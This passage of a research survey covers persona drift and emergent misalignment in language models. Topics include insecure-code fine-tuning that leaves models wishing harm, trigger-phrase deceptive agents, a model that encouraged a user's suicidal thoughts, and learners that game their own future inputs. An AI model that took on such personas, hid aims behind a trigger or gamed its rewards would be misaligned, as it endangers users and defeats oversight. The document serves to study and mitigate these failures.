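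This makes the word "inevitable" accurate, but it supports little of the worry, because the first B can take a very long time to appear. With a ten-reply window, a conversation that opens with ten A's runs for about 2,050 more replies on average before the first B. Each one-reply increase in the window roughly doubles that wait, so with a window of 100 replies the average is more than 10³⁰ replies.

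A more patient bad character is much more dangerous. If it misbehaves only once in a thousand replies, 1,000 good replies lower its probability only from 50 to about 27 per cent. With a context window of that length, the first bad reply would then come after about 3,700 more replies on average. Nardo accepted that the commenters were probably right about the mathematics, but suggested that training had already eliminated bad characters that misbehave half the time. Those remaining would each wait for a particular phrase. Their good behaviour before that phrase would give the model no evidence against them, but even a long conversation wouldn't make them misbehave unless the phrase appeared. Nardo also withdrew the claim that the change to a bad character is inevitable, noting that a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

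The premise also holds if no character stays good forever. One commenter questioned whether a language model gives any weight to a character that always stays good, since the model learns to predict the next token from the text so far, not to choose among lifelong policies. The doubt is fair, because the toy model simply assigns the reliable character a probability of one half. Nobody knows what that probability would be in a real network.

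The claim that a conversation stays with the bad character also needs support. Fiction has villains who reform and good people who pretend to be bad, like Captain Renault in *Casablanca*. Nardo thought such double agents have little weight and would still be deceptive. Another commenter added that good characters turn bad in stories more often than bad ones turn good. These points make a return to the good character less likely but don't rule it out.

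All of these calculations treat the model as a Bayesian reasoner that weighs characters against one another. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes much the same account of how examples in a prompt change a model's persona, and tests it in five domains. It predicts a sudden change in behaviour as examples accumulate. Ordinary evidence can produce such a jump once the odds pass one to one, without any special pull towards bad characters.

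### Changing the character without changing the weights

*Research Report Incorrectness Cascades Corrected* describes a preregistered test of the drift claim that varied only the prompt. A March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered simple questions, such as whether apples are red or blue, after a transcript in which it appeared to have already given between zero and ten wrong answers. The test used ten different instructions, usually with 100 random selections of questions for each combination of instruction and number of wrong answers.

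Under seven of the ten instructions, one planted error made no significant difference. The model's error rate exceeded 10 per cent only after at least three planted errors. It then rose by about 7 percentage points with each further one, to about 70 per cent after ten. This resembles a gradual weighing of evidence more than a collapse after one line.

Another instruction told the model to be consistent with its previous answers, and another told it to choose at the start between being a "Luigi" who is always right and a "Waluigi" who is always wrong. Under both, the error rate passed 90 per cent by the fourth planted error, so a fast collapse is possible when the prompt says that the character never changes. The remaining instruction told the model to answer incorrectly, and it nearly always did.

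The result is evidence against relying on descriptions of good characters to prevent errors. One of the seven ordinary instructions said that the model always answers correctly, and another said that its answers are helpful, honest and harmless. Neither kept the error rate below 60 per cent after ten planted errors. The test also included prompts that described the model as having an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000, to check Nardo's suggestion that exaggerated praise backfires. Higher IQs made no significant difference to how quickly the errors spread.

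Giving a wrong answer about apples is very different from having a malign aim. The test also used inserted errors, and under most instructions the model would rarely have made the first few by itself. The report suggests that correct answers may be a stable state to which the model returns after a slip, which would be the reverse of Nardo's conjecture, but it doesn't include the long conversations needed to test this.

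In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight chat models play 275 roles, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and hive minds, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. For every role, they averaged each model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the model's activations when it acted as its ordinary assistant. This gave a direction they called the Assistant axis. The model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual character at any moment.

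The researchers next had other AI models play the user in conversations with each chat model. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its previous position. If models fell into a character and stayed there, the previous position should matter more. The measure is an imperfect test of this, because the user's latest message also reflects the conversation so far.

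Earlier text still had some effect. In another experiment, the first exchange gave a model a role and the second asked a harmful question. The further the role had taken the model from its usual assistant character, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Angel and demon roles took the model about equally far, but demon roles led to more harmful answers, so a character far from the assistant is not necessarily malicious.

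Lu and colleagues also found a way to hold the character in place. A program raises the activations to a set level along the axis, but only when they fall below it. In two of the models, this reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The method changes neither the prompt nor the weights, but it needs access to the network's internals, and a good deal of the harmful behaviour remains.

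The axis seems to originate before post-training. When the researchers pushed base models' activations towards the assistant end, the models more often continued "My job is to" in the voice of a therapist or consultant. So a user who prompts a base model to act as a helpful expert draws on some of the same material that developers use to make a chatbot's character.

### Emergent misalignment

Developers can also change the character by accident through training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. This is called emergent misalignment. These experiments changed the models' weights, unlike the tests with planted answers.

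In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four models. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked every version Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. GPT-4o rated how aligned the answers were, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
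|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two OpenAI models give the clearest result because training on secure code did not harm them. The Qwen models' scores fell somewhat even after training on secure code, and their answers became much less coherent after training on either kind of code. The judge could score only 140 of the 240 answers from the Qwen3.5 model trained on insecure code.

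In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain emergent misalignment by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. Someone who slips security holes into a colleague's program is probably not a competent and ethical assistant, and may well be malicious. Training on such answers therefore shifts the model towards malicious characters in general. The same reasoning covers a harmless example. Someone who uses archaic names for birds probably lives in the nineteenth century, and a model trained to use those names went on to state that the United States has 38 states.

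The best evidence for this explanation comes from inoculation prompting. When developers train on the same insecure code but change the request so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues argue that writing insecure code on request shows only that the assistant follows instructions. If the code itself caused the misalignment, the wording of the request probably wouldn't matter so much.

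A prompt can have a similar effect without any change to the model's weights. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow harmful examples in a prompt can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reported that misbehaviour spread when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. The effect also depended on the model and on the content of the examples. The difference between the two framings fits the idea that a model uses its prompt to infer who is speaking, since a quoted document is much weaker evidence about the speaker than the speaker's own earlier words.

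### Features, vectors and a dissent

Several groups have looked inside fine-tuned models for the character that training brought out. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared activations before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features. One especially important feature, which they called a "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training data. Strengthening this feature made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. They could also reverse the misalignment by fine-tuning on a small amount of benign data, even if the data had nothing to do with alignment.

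Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Adjusting single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

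In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a model with a system prompt describing an evil character and again with one describing a kind character. They called the difference between the activations a persona vector. Prompts define these vectors, but the main finding concerns the weights, because narrow fine-tuning moved models along the vectors in general.

These results are probably the closest thing to physical support for Nardo's information argument. If one internal direction represents a trait, pushing one way along it strengthens the trait and pushing the other way weakens it, so reversing the sign of the kindness direction is enough to produce cruelty. But researchers made these changes by editing activations, which doesn't show that a few words from a user would have the same effect, or that describing a kind character makes the cruel one more likely.

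Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training data. They then fine-tuned the model and rated its answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They found no such trend when they instead prompted a model to adopt an evil persona.

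The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They did not find one direction of misalignment common to all the models. The directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but the medical direction had almost no similarity to the one from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model misaligned by bad medical advice made it worse.

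The correlation looks stronger than it would for single prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the network layer with the best result. Still, the contrast with prompted personas is hard to dismiss. Fine-tuning may bring out a malicious character mainly in situations that resemble the training data, while an evil prompt would bring one out everywhere. That could reconcile the contrast with the persona features. If so, a developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on subjects unlike its training data will underestimate the damage.

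### Losing the ability to play any character

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. They call this persona-model collapse. A model that had only switched from the assistant to a villain would still behave consistently, whereas a model with this damage might portray every character badly.

To test this, they had each version of their four models play 100 personas and answer 30 questions about morality, ten times each. For example, a model playing a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants rated, from 0 to 5, whether all children need to learn respect for authority. The researchers computed two measures from the ratings. Susceptibility is the spread between different personas' average answers to a question, averaged over all the questions. Robustness is one divided by the average spread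 among repeated answers from the same persona to the same question, so it is lower when a persona's answers vary more.

Fine-tuning on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70 per cent on average and lowered robustness by 75 per cent. The larger spread between personas could be a sign of collapse, because histograms of the ratings show that the answers had moved to the ends of the scale. Personas that had differed by degrees now tended to agree or disagree completely. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after secure code and 73 per cent after insecure code.

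Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered robustness by 60 per cent, so much of the damage came from fine-tuning itself. But when answers varied after fine-tuning on secure code, they usually moved by one point. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o's answers to the same question in the same role differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

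A loss of ability doesn't explain the insecure models' answers. None did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes when it had to look up numbers in a table and reply in the questionnaire's format. Adopting a villain's persona doesn't explain the answers either. The original models rated care and fairness lower when they played toxic people, whereas most of the insecure models, answering without a role, gave high ratings to nearly everything.

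The model's internal activations provide some further, weaker evidence. In Qwen3-235B, the researchers measured how many independent directions the activations effectively used to distinguish 1,000 personas. At the last layer, the number was 10.5 per cent lower after training on insecure code than before, about 7 percentage points more than the change after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two was only about half a percentage point, and the comparison uses only one training run of each kind.

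The behavioural figures also changed between versions of the paper. Costa and Vicente earlier reported a 55 per cent rise in susceptibility and a 65 per cent fall in robustness for a set of models that included DeepSeek-V3.1, which they later excluded because it answered most of the open-ended questions with code. With other harmful datasets and gentler training, susceptibility in two Qwen models rose by only 4 to 16 per cent. The shift to extreme answers is therefore better established than the explanation for it, and the models may also be moving towards bad characters at the same time.

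### How much a prompt can secure

A prompt's description of a good character is evidence about who is speaking, and the model weighs it against the rest of the text. Ten wrong answers outweighed an explicit statement that the speaker is always right. Users who rely on a described character therefore have to control the rest of the context too. Harmful material that the model has to read should appear as a document to consult, not as something the character wrote. Nardo advises choosing text that an unwanted character would be unlikely to write, which is a much stricter requirement than praising the wanted character.

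Any further training can undo this work, even if the prompt stays the same. After fine-tuning, the same description of Alice may produce a different character, or a cruder one whose answers change from day to day. Developers would have to retest the character after every round of training, including on prompts similar to the new data. Inoculation prompting can reduce the damage, but only for bad behaviour that developers know is in the data and can describe.

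Even a perfectly stable character would address only the risk from simulated agents, because a learned optimizer could play Alice for as long as that served its own aim. Marks and colleagues say they don't know whether today's assistants contain any source of agency besides the character.

The same problem can develop more slowly in the technical report from the opening example. The user writes a title and an opening paragraph that suggest a careful human author, but by page forty the model is predicting from those few lines and 39 pages of its own output. If an early page happens to contain something that a deceptive author would be more likely to write than a careful one, it influences the model's predictions for every later page.

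## Short contexts, resets and repeated sampling

A user could ask for a few pages of the technical report at a time and return to the original prompt before each request, so that an early page doesn't influence all the later ones. The user could also have the model write the report many times and compare the results. Both measures take little effort and need no access to the network's internals. But a reset works only if nothing carries an unwanted character into the next run, and generating many reports gives such a character more chances to appear.

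### What carries a character forward

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so predicting a character leaves no record in the network. The character can persist only if the model later receives text that reflects it.

Within a conversation, the context window preserves a character because everything the character has written stays there as evidence about who is speaking. Some products also have a stored memory, where a program saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the prompts of later ones. If a model playing a conspiratorial friend saves the note "we don't trust doctors", the next conversation starts with part of that character already in the prompt.

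Outputs can also return by longer routes. An agent may open a file it wrote last week, or a web search may find a page that a chatbot wrote. Developers may then include that page in the next model's training data. Clearing the context window doesn't block any of these routes.

### Resets and sliding windows

A reset discards the conversation and restores the original prompt. When the text gets too long, a sliding window drops the oldest part, including the prompt, and keeps the newest.

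Suppose a window holds 8,000 tokens, the prompt describing Alice takes up 500, and each question and answer takes up 400. The prompt starts to fall out of the window during the nineteenth exchange and is gone by the end of the twentieth. If Alice has become rude by then, the window contains her rude answers but not the description of her as polite.

Developers can avoid this by keeping the prompt and dropping only old conversation. Coding agents often use compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier text and the summary replaces it.

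| Method | Original prompt | Early conversation | Recent conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Sliding window | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Sliding window with a fixed prompt | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Compaction | Usually kept | Summarised | Kept or summarised |

Nardo, whose toy model of two characters is described above, remarked that a finite window favours characters that a short text can establish. Suppose each polite reply raises the odds of a reliably polite character by a factor of 1.1. A hundred replies would favour that character by about 14,000 to one, but a window of ten replies would favour it by only about 2.6 to one. A single insult, however, may be enough to establish a rude character.

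Nardo concluded that short context windows favour bad characters. If the context is reset, whether this happens depends on the prompt, which has to supply all the evidence for the wanted character each time. A few words of description may not be enough.

### Evidence that length matters

In February 2023 Microsoft gave testers a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and in some long conversations it insulted them or declared its love. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes picked up the tone of the user's questions. On 17 February the company capped conversations at five turns, each a question and its answer, after which users had to start again with a clean context. The cap was an emergency measure, not a controlled test of conversation length, and Microsoft soon began to relax it.

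In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot keeps following its instruction during a conversation. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to be joyful. At every round they replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program scored whether the reply followed the instruction. Across 200 of these conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less as the rounds went on and gradually adopted its partner's.

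Li and colleagues hypothesized that the model drifted from its instructions because its attention to the prompt declined. In a smaller LLaMA model, the share of attention on the prompt fell sharply between turns but stayed almost constant while the model was writing. If this is the cause, a base model continuing one uninterrupted report might keep to its opening better than a chatbot keeps to its instructions. But the evidence for this attention pattern comes from one part of the network in 12 conversations.

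Later studies agree that the effect of instructions fades. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), some of them found that models eventually return to their default behaviour. This may be harmless if the default is a well-behaved assistant, but it is a problem for a user who has asked for the work of a careful human scientist, because a chatbot's default character is an AI.

The subject of a conversation can also move a model away from its usual assistant character. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept their models close to that character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

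OpenAI described a similar problem in August 2025, saying that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A cap on turns would help, but it would also interrupt a long coding session that was going well.

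### Models that talk to themselves

When two copies of a model talk to each other, no human steers the conversation back to an ordinary subject. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in such conversations. According to the summary in Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), more than 90 per cent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to symbols with hardly any words.

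One possible explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more enthusiasm than the other just showed. If enthusiasm rose by 5 per cent every turn, it would reach about 1.6 times its original level after ten turns and 11 times after fifty. A short conversation would therefore end before the effect became obvious.

Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and plotted how these changed. Copies of the same model tended to end in a region characteristic of that model. This still happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

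Their main score is less convincing than the plots. They divide the distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's responses, and count any value above one as separation. But the distance includes the spread of both models, so the score would exceed one even if the two models' responses overlapped completely.

When different models debated, some influenced their partners much more than others. Claude Haiku, for instance, drew other models towards its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. None of these end states was malign, but they show a limit of resets, because a tendency that comes from the weights will develop again in the next long conversation.

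### Agents that work for hours

Coding agents may take thousands of steps and go through several compactions in one session. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied 57 sessions donated by users, mostly software work. At various points they copied the context and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length.

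Another model rated from 0 to 3 how well each answer kept to an assistant's usual manner, which includes saying that it has no preferences. Seventeen of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the text of one long session than after filler. Replacing the session with a summary did not work as a reset, since the 169 compactions in the whole collection changed this gap by only 0.03 points on average.

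Keeping the sessions short would not have helped much either, because the change was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the models seem to have been responding to the kind of text rather than to the events of a particular session. A brief reminder of the assistant's character restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. It also helped them keep to a required output format, but so did an equally long exchange that said nothing about that character.

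The size of the effect depends on which model judges it. When Ding and colleagues used five judge models on the whole collection, the judges disagreed about whether the average change was positive or negative. Some measures that needed no judge did show a change in style. But these results involve harmless traits, such as admitting to liking Python, so they are weak evidence about whether a dangerous character would survive compaction.

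### The arithmetic of drawing again

Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of predicting a malign author each time it writes the technical report. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n reports has such an author is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 reports. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point more generally, writing that if the chance per run is p, a user can expect to encounter a deceptive agent after about 1/p runs.

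However, the draws may not be independent. The model may assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to a malign AI existing in a world that fits the prompt, while the user, who doesn't know which, puts the chance at 1 per cent. In that case either all the reports have a malign author or none does, and the risk stays at 1 per cent however many reports the user draws.

In an intermediate case, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the prompt leads the model to predict a malign author 10 per cent of the time, and other prompts carry no risk. A single draw still has a 1 per cent risk, but the risk from many draws from the same prompt levels off at 10 per cent.

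| Number of draws | Independent | Partly correlated | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

If the draws are independent, a user can reduce the risk by taking a majority vote. When two out of three runs must agree, malign authors can decide the answer only if they write at least two of the runs, and the probability of that is about 0.03 per cent. Voting does not reduce the risk if the draws are fully correlated.

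Hubinger and colleagues think voting could make it much safer to draw many predictions, unless a single malign prediction could be catastrophic, for example because the predicted AI tries to hack the computers running the model. Voting also works best for questions with short answers. Two sound reports on the same problem will rarely match, so a user could take a vote on a particular claim but not on the whole text.

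### Choosing the best draw

Voting favours answers that the model gives often, while picking the best of n reports favours unusual ones. Picking the best is therefore a form of optimization, even though the model and prompt stay the same. If 1 per cent of reports were malign and those always looked best, a user who picked the best of 100 independent draws would have a 63 per cent chance of choosing a malign one.

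We can calculate how far this selection shifts what the user sees from the model's ordinary output. Each report has a rank u, the fraction of the model's possible reports that score lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has the probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n could be the best and the other n − 1 must all score lower.

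The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two distributions. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the old one, taken over the selected reports:

divergence = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because the average of ln u for the best of n draws is −1/n. The formula assumes that no two reports tie, and ties can only make the divergence smaller. The formula gives a divergence of 0.19 for the best of two, 1.4 for the best of ten and 3.6 for the best of 100.

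By comparison, restricting the model to the top 1 per cent of its own reports would give a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6. Picking the best of 100 reports is therefore a slightly weaker form of selection. Like an ambitious prompt, it favours whichever author is most likely to produce excellent work, and that author may be an AI.

Selecting the best of n reports makes any kind of report at most n times as likely, since nuⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n. If a malign author has a 1 in a million chance of appearing in each draw, picking the best of 100 raises this to at most 1 in 10,000.

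### Running in parallel or in series

Repeated runs can also each handle part of a research problem. Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting the problem up and asking for a separate short-term prediction about each part. If nobody knows how to split it, the prompt could describe a world where researchers have found a good way to do so.

Running the predictions in series is more dangerous because the model may attribute the earlier research to a powerful AI, as in Jermyn's example of two consecutive five-year predictions. After enough rounds, the model might correctly conclude that the research came from a predictor like itself. Hubinger and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because the most likely predictor of that kind may not be aligned.

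A model may also recognise its own writing. If it then predicts what it would itself say next, any continuation is correct, so accuracy no longer limits what it writes. This is more likely if the model is better at recognising its own text than at writing text it cannot tell from a human's. Hubinger and colleagues expect recognition to be easier. The problem can arise even in a single run, since a model always generates text by continuing its own output. However, companies have a commercial reason to fix it, as they do with models that merely extend prompts.

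A series of runs also lets a model make its task easier. If it optimized for accuracy over the whole series, it could choose an early prediction that made the later ones easier. Even a model that optimized only for the accuracy of its current prediction might do this if it was uncertain which run it was in.

### Resets during training

Training can reward a model for changing its own future inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender. The recommender can become more accurate by predicting users' clicks better, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

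Their simplest test uses a learner that repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero next time. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have a total expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes all the error on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

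Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting zero, because it only reduces the error on the current step. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. Learners that had made their own future steps easier scored better and were copied more often, so large populations often failed.

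A learner can fail even without this outer process. In a related test, the researchers used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to consider only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, it still persistently chose the action that brought a reward one step later. Its current action tended to match its previous one, so it wrongly credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had produced.

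Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy that works somewhat like a reset. They rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes a copy, a different learner benefits. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tests, although some small populations still showed it up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in their simulation of news recommendation.

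Pre-training on a fixed dataset doesn't create this incentive to change users, but it could return if a developer released several versions of a model, kept the one with the best results among users and trained its successor from that. Capping conversations at five turns would not prevent this, because users changed by one conversation would come back for the next.

### What stays in the weights

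Resetting the context doesn't remove a learned optimizer, because every new run uses the same weights. If the network has an aim of its own, it has that aim from the first token, without any memory of earlier runs. An optimizer that misbehaves only when it sees a certain phrase could still do so after a million short conversations in which the phrase never appeared. Resets also don't remove an aim that post-training has built into the weights.

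Short runs might still hinder such a network, because a plan with many steps needs somewhere to record progress. But copies that compute the same thing from similar prompts could follow a common plan without exchanging messages. A majority vote among the copies would also help little, since every copy would have the same aim.

Resets help slightly more against the simulation-hypothesis route. They keep the text from becoming more improbable as the context grows, but an original prompt that is already improbable enough to suggest a simulation will still do so in every run.

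### The cost of cutting up long tasks

Short runs also remove information that the model needs. Ding and colleagues had three models choose the next tool call at 25 points in coding tasks, after reading either one of Claude's sessions or an equally long session from an unrelated task. The models chose more accurately after reading Claude's sessions. Most of the benefit came where the session was from the task at hand, and it almost disappeared where the session's recent work was on something else. When they counted missing or unreadable calls as failures, all three models still did better with Claude's sessions, but the difference was statistically significant for only one.

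Cutting up a task also leaves the model less room to reason in writing, and written reasoning can partly replace computation inside the network. Some work cannot be done in parallel. If part seven of the technical report depends on a lemma from part three, somebody has to copy the lemma into the new prompt. Copying it unchecked brings in whatever the author of part three wanted to put there. Having a person check it first keeps the runs separate, but then the report advances only as fast as people can check it.

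## Keeping predictors free of reinforcement learning

Resetting the context can't remove an aim that training has put into the weights. Developers could instead avoid reinforcement learning (RL), the kind of training that seems most likely to create such an aim. In RL, the model writes a text, a person or program scores it, and gradient descent changes the weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct or whether code passes its tests.

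Reinforcement learning (RL) scores a model on what its own text achieves, rather than on how well it predicts existing text, as pre-training does. Researchers often use RL to train agents from scratch, which raises the worry that it will also turn a predictor into an agent. This outcome is less clear when training starts from a good predictor and changes it only slightly.

### A new conditional or a new agent

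Hubinger and colleagues call the optimistic possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model remains a predictor after RLHF, and the rewards condition the predictions that the pre-trained model could already make. For example, rewarding a model whenever a cat appears in its predicted camera image would have the same effect as telling it that the camera shows a cat. Rewards would then be more flexible than prompts, because a prompt has to contain the exact text that the model should take as observed, while a reward can favor any text that meets certain conditions.

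If the hypothesis is true, developers can choose rewards the way earlier sections recommend choosing prompts. Otherwise, the trained model may be an agent that keeps pursuing its objective whatever conditional they choose. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could be false. One is the fine-tuning route described earlier, in which training reduces the prediction of a helpful agent to that agent's core optimization.

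The other explanation is about which network is simplest to describe. A prompt supplies the conditional from outside the model, but after RL the weights have to encode it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it takes 10,000 bits to describe the sort of helpfulness that earns high rewards, and 500 bits to describe an agent with a simple goal. If the agent works out during training what the raters want, and provides it so that training doesn't change its goal, it earns the same rewards with a much shorter description.

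Which story is more relevant depends on whether the starting point of training or a general preference for simple networks mainly determines the result. Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the starting point matters, because it is probably a real predictor. Developers could then also mix ordinary pre-training into the RL, so the network has to keep its general ability to predict.

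The hypothesis is hard to test by watching the model's behaviour, because a predictor that predicts an agent also behaves like one. A model that pursued goals much more coherently than people do would be some evidence against the hypothesis, but it might still be predicting an unusually coherent agent.

### Rewards as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the best theoretical support for the hypothesis in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that a model trained only to maximise reward should end up producing only the highest-scoring text. To prevent this, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the previous section applied to picking the best of several reports. Here it measures how far the new model has moved from the pre-trained one.

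Let p(x) be the probability that the pre-trained model gives to a text x, r(x) the reward for that text, and b the strength of the penalty. Training tries to find the model π that maximises

average of r(x) − b × average of ln(π(x) / p(x))

where both averages are over texts that π produces. Now define another distribution,

π\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into b ln Z minus b times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Since Z doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, the best possible model is π\* itself.

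This is Bayes' rule with the pre-trained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. A smaller b makes the same reward count as stronger evidence.

To apply the formula to the technical report from the opening example, suppose the pre-trained model assigns probability 0.9 to a careful human having written it, 0.099 to an exceptional human and 0.001 to a manipulative AI. Raters give the careful human's report a reward of 0, the exceptional human's 1 and the AI's 2, because the AI is best at impressing them.

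| Author | Reward | Before RL | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human | 0 | 90% | 76% | 53% | 2% |
| Exceptional human | 1 | 9.9% | 23% | 43% | 39% |
| Manipulative AI | 2 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 59% |

All of these models are still predictors, because each is the pre-trained distribution updated on evidence. However, the model with the weakest penalty usually predicts a manipulative AI. So even if the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is entirely true, the model's output could still be dangerous, for the same reason that a very ambitious prompt is dangerous.

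Hubinger and colleagues suggest a reward that limits the size of the update. Raters could estimate the probability that a report is sound, and developers could use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If b is 1, exp(r) is then the raters' estimate. If the raters gave the three reports probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the AI's share would rise only from 0.1 to 0.18 per cent. This kind of reward can multiply an author's share by at most one divided by the average estimate, or about 1.9 in this example.

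Real training may not reach the distribution in the formula. RL often causes mode collapse, in which a model settles on one successful kind of answer and stops producing equally good alternatives. The formula doesn't predict this, and Hubinger and colleagues take it as a hint that there may be other, more worrying differences. Many developers also limit the divergence by stopping training early instead of using an explicit penalty. The choice may not matter much, since Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the explicit penalty led to higher scores on the measured reward but no improvement in what the reward was meant to measure.

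A more basic limitation is that the formula describes which texts a model produces, not how it computes them. A deceptive agent that produced the same texts throughout training would fit the formula equally well. Even if training produces a predictor, developers may not know which conditional they have given it. High rewards for helpfulness fit both "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful".

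### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply a similar idea to post-training in general. In their persona selection model, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of what a chatbot does. Marks and colleagues don't know how much this account leaves out, and they describe a range of views about it.

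In the operating-system view, the network is like a program that runs a simulation and has no goals of its own. Any pursuit of goals comes from the Assistant, who is a person in the simulation. Post-training may add simple parts such as a content filter, but not a second agent.

In the shoggoth view, named after an internet drawing of a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask, the network has aims of its own, which may be very unlike any human's. On this view, it plays the Assistant only because this serves its aims, and it could stop doing so in an unusual situation.

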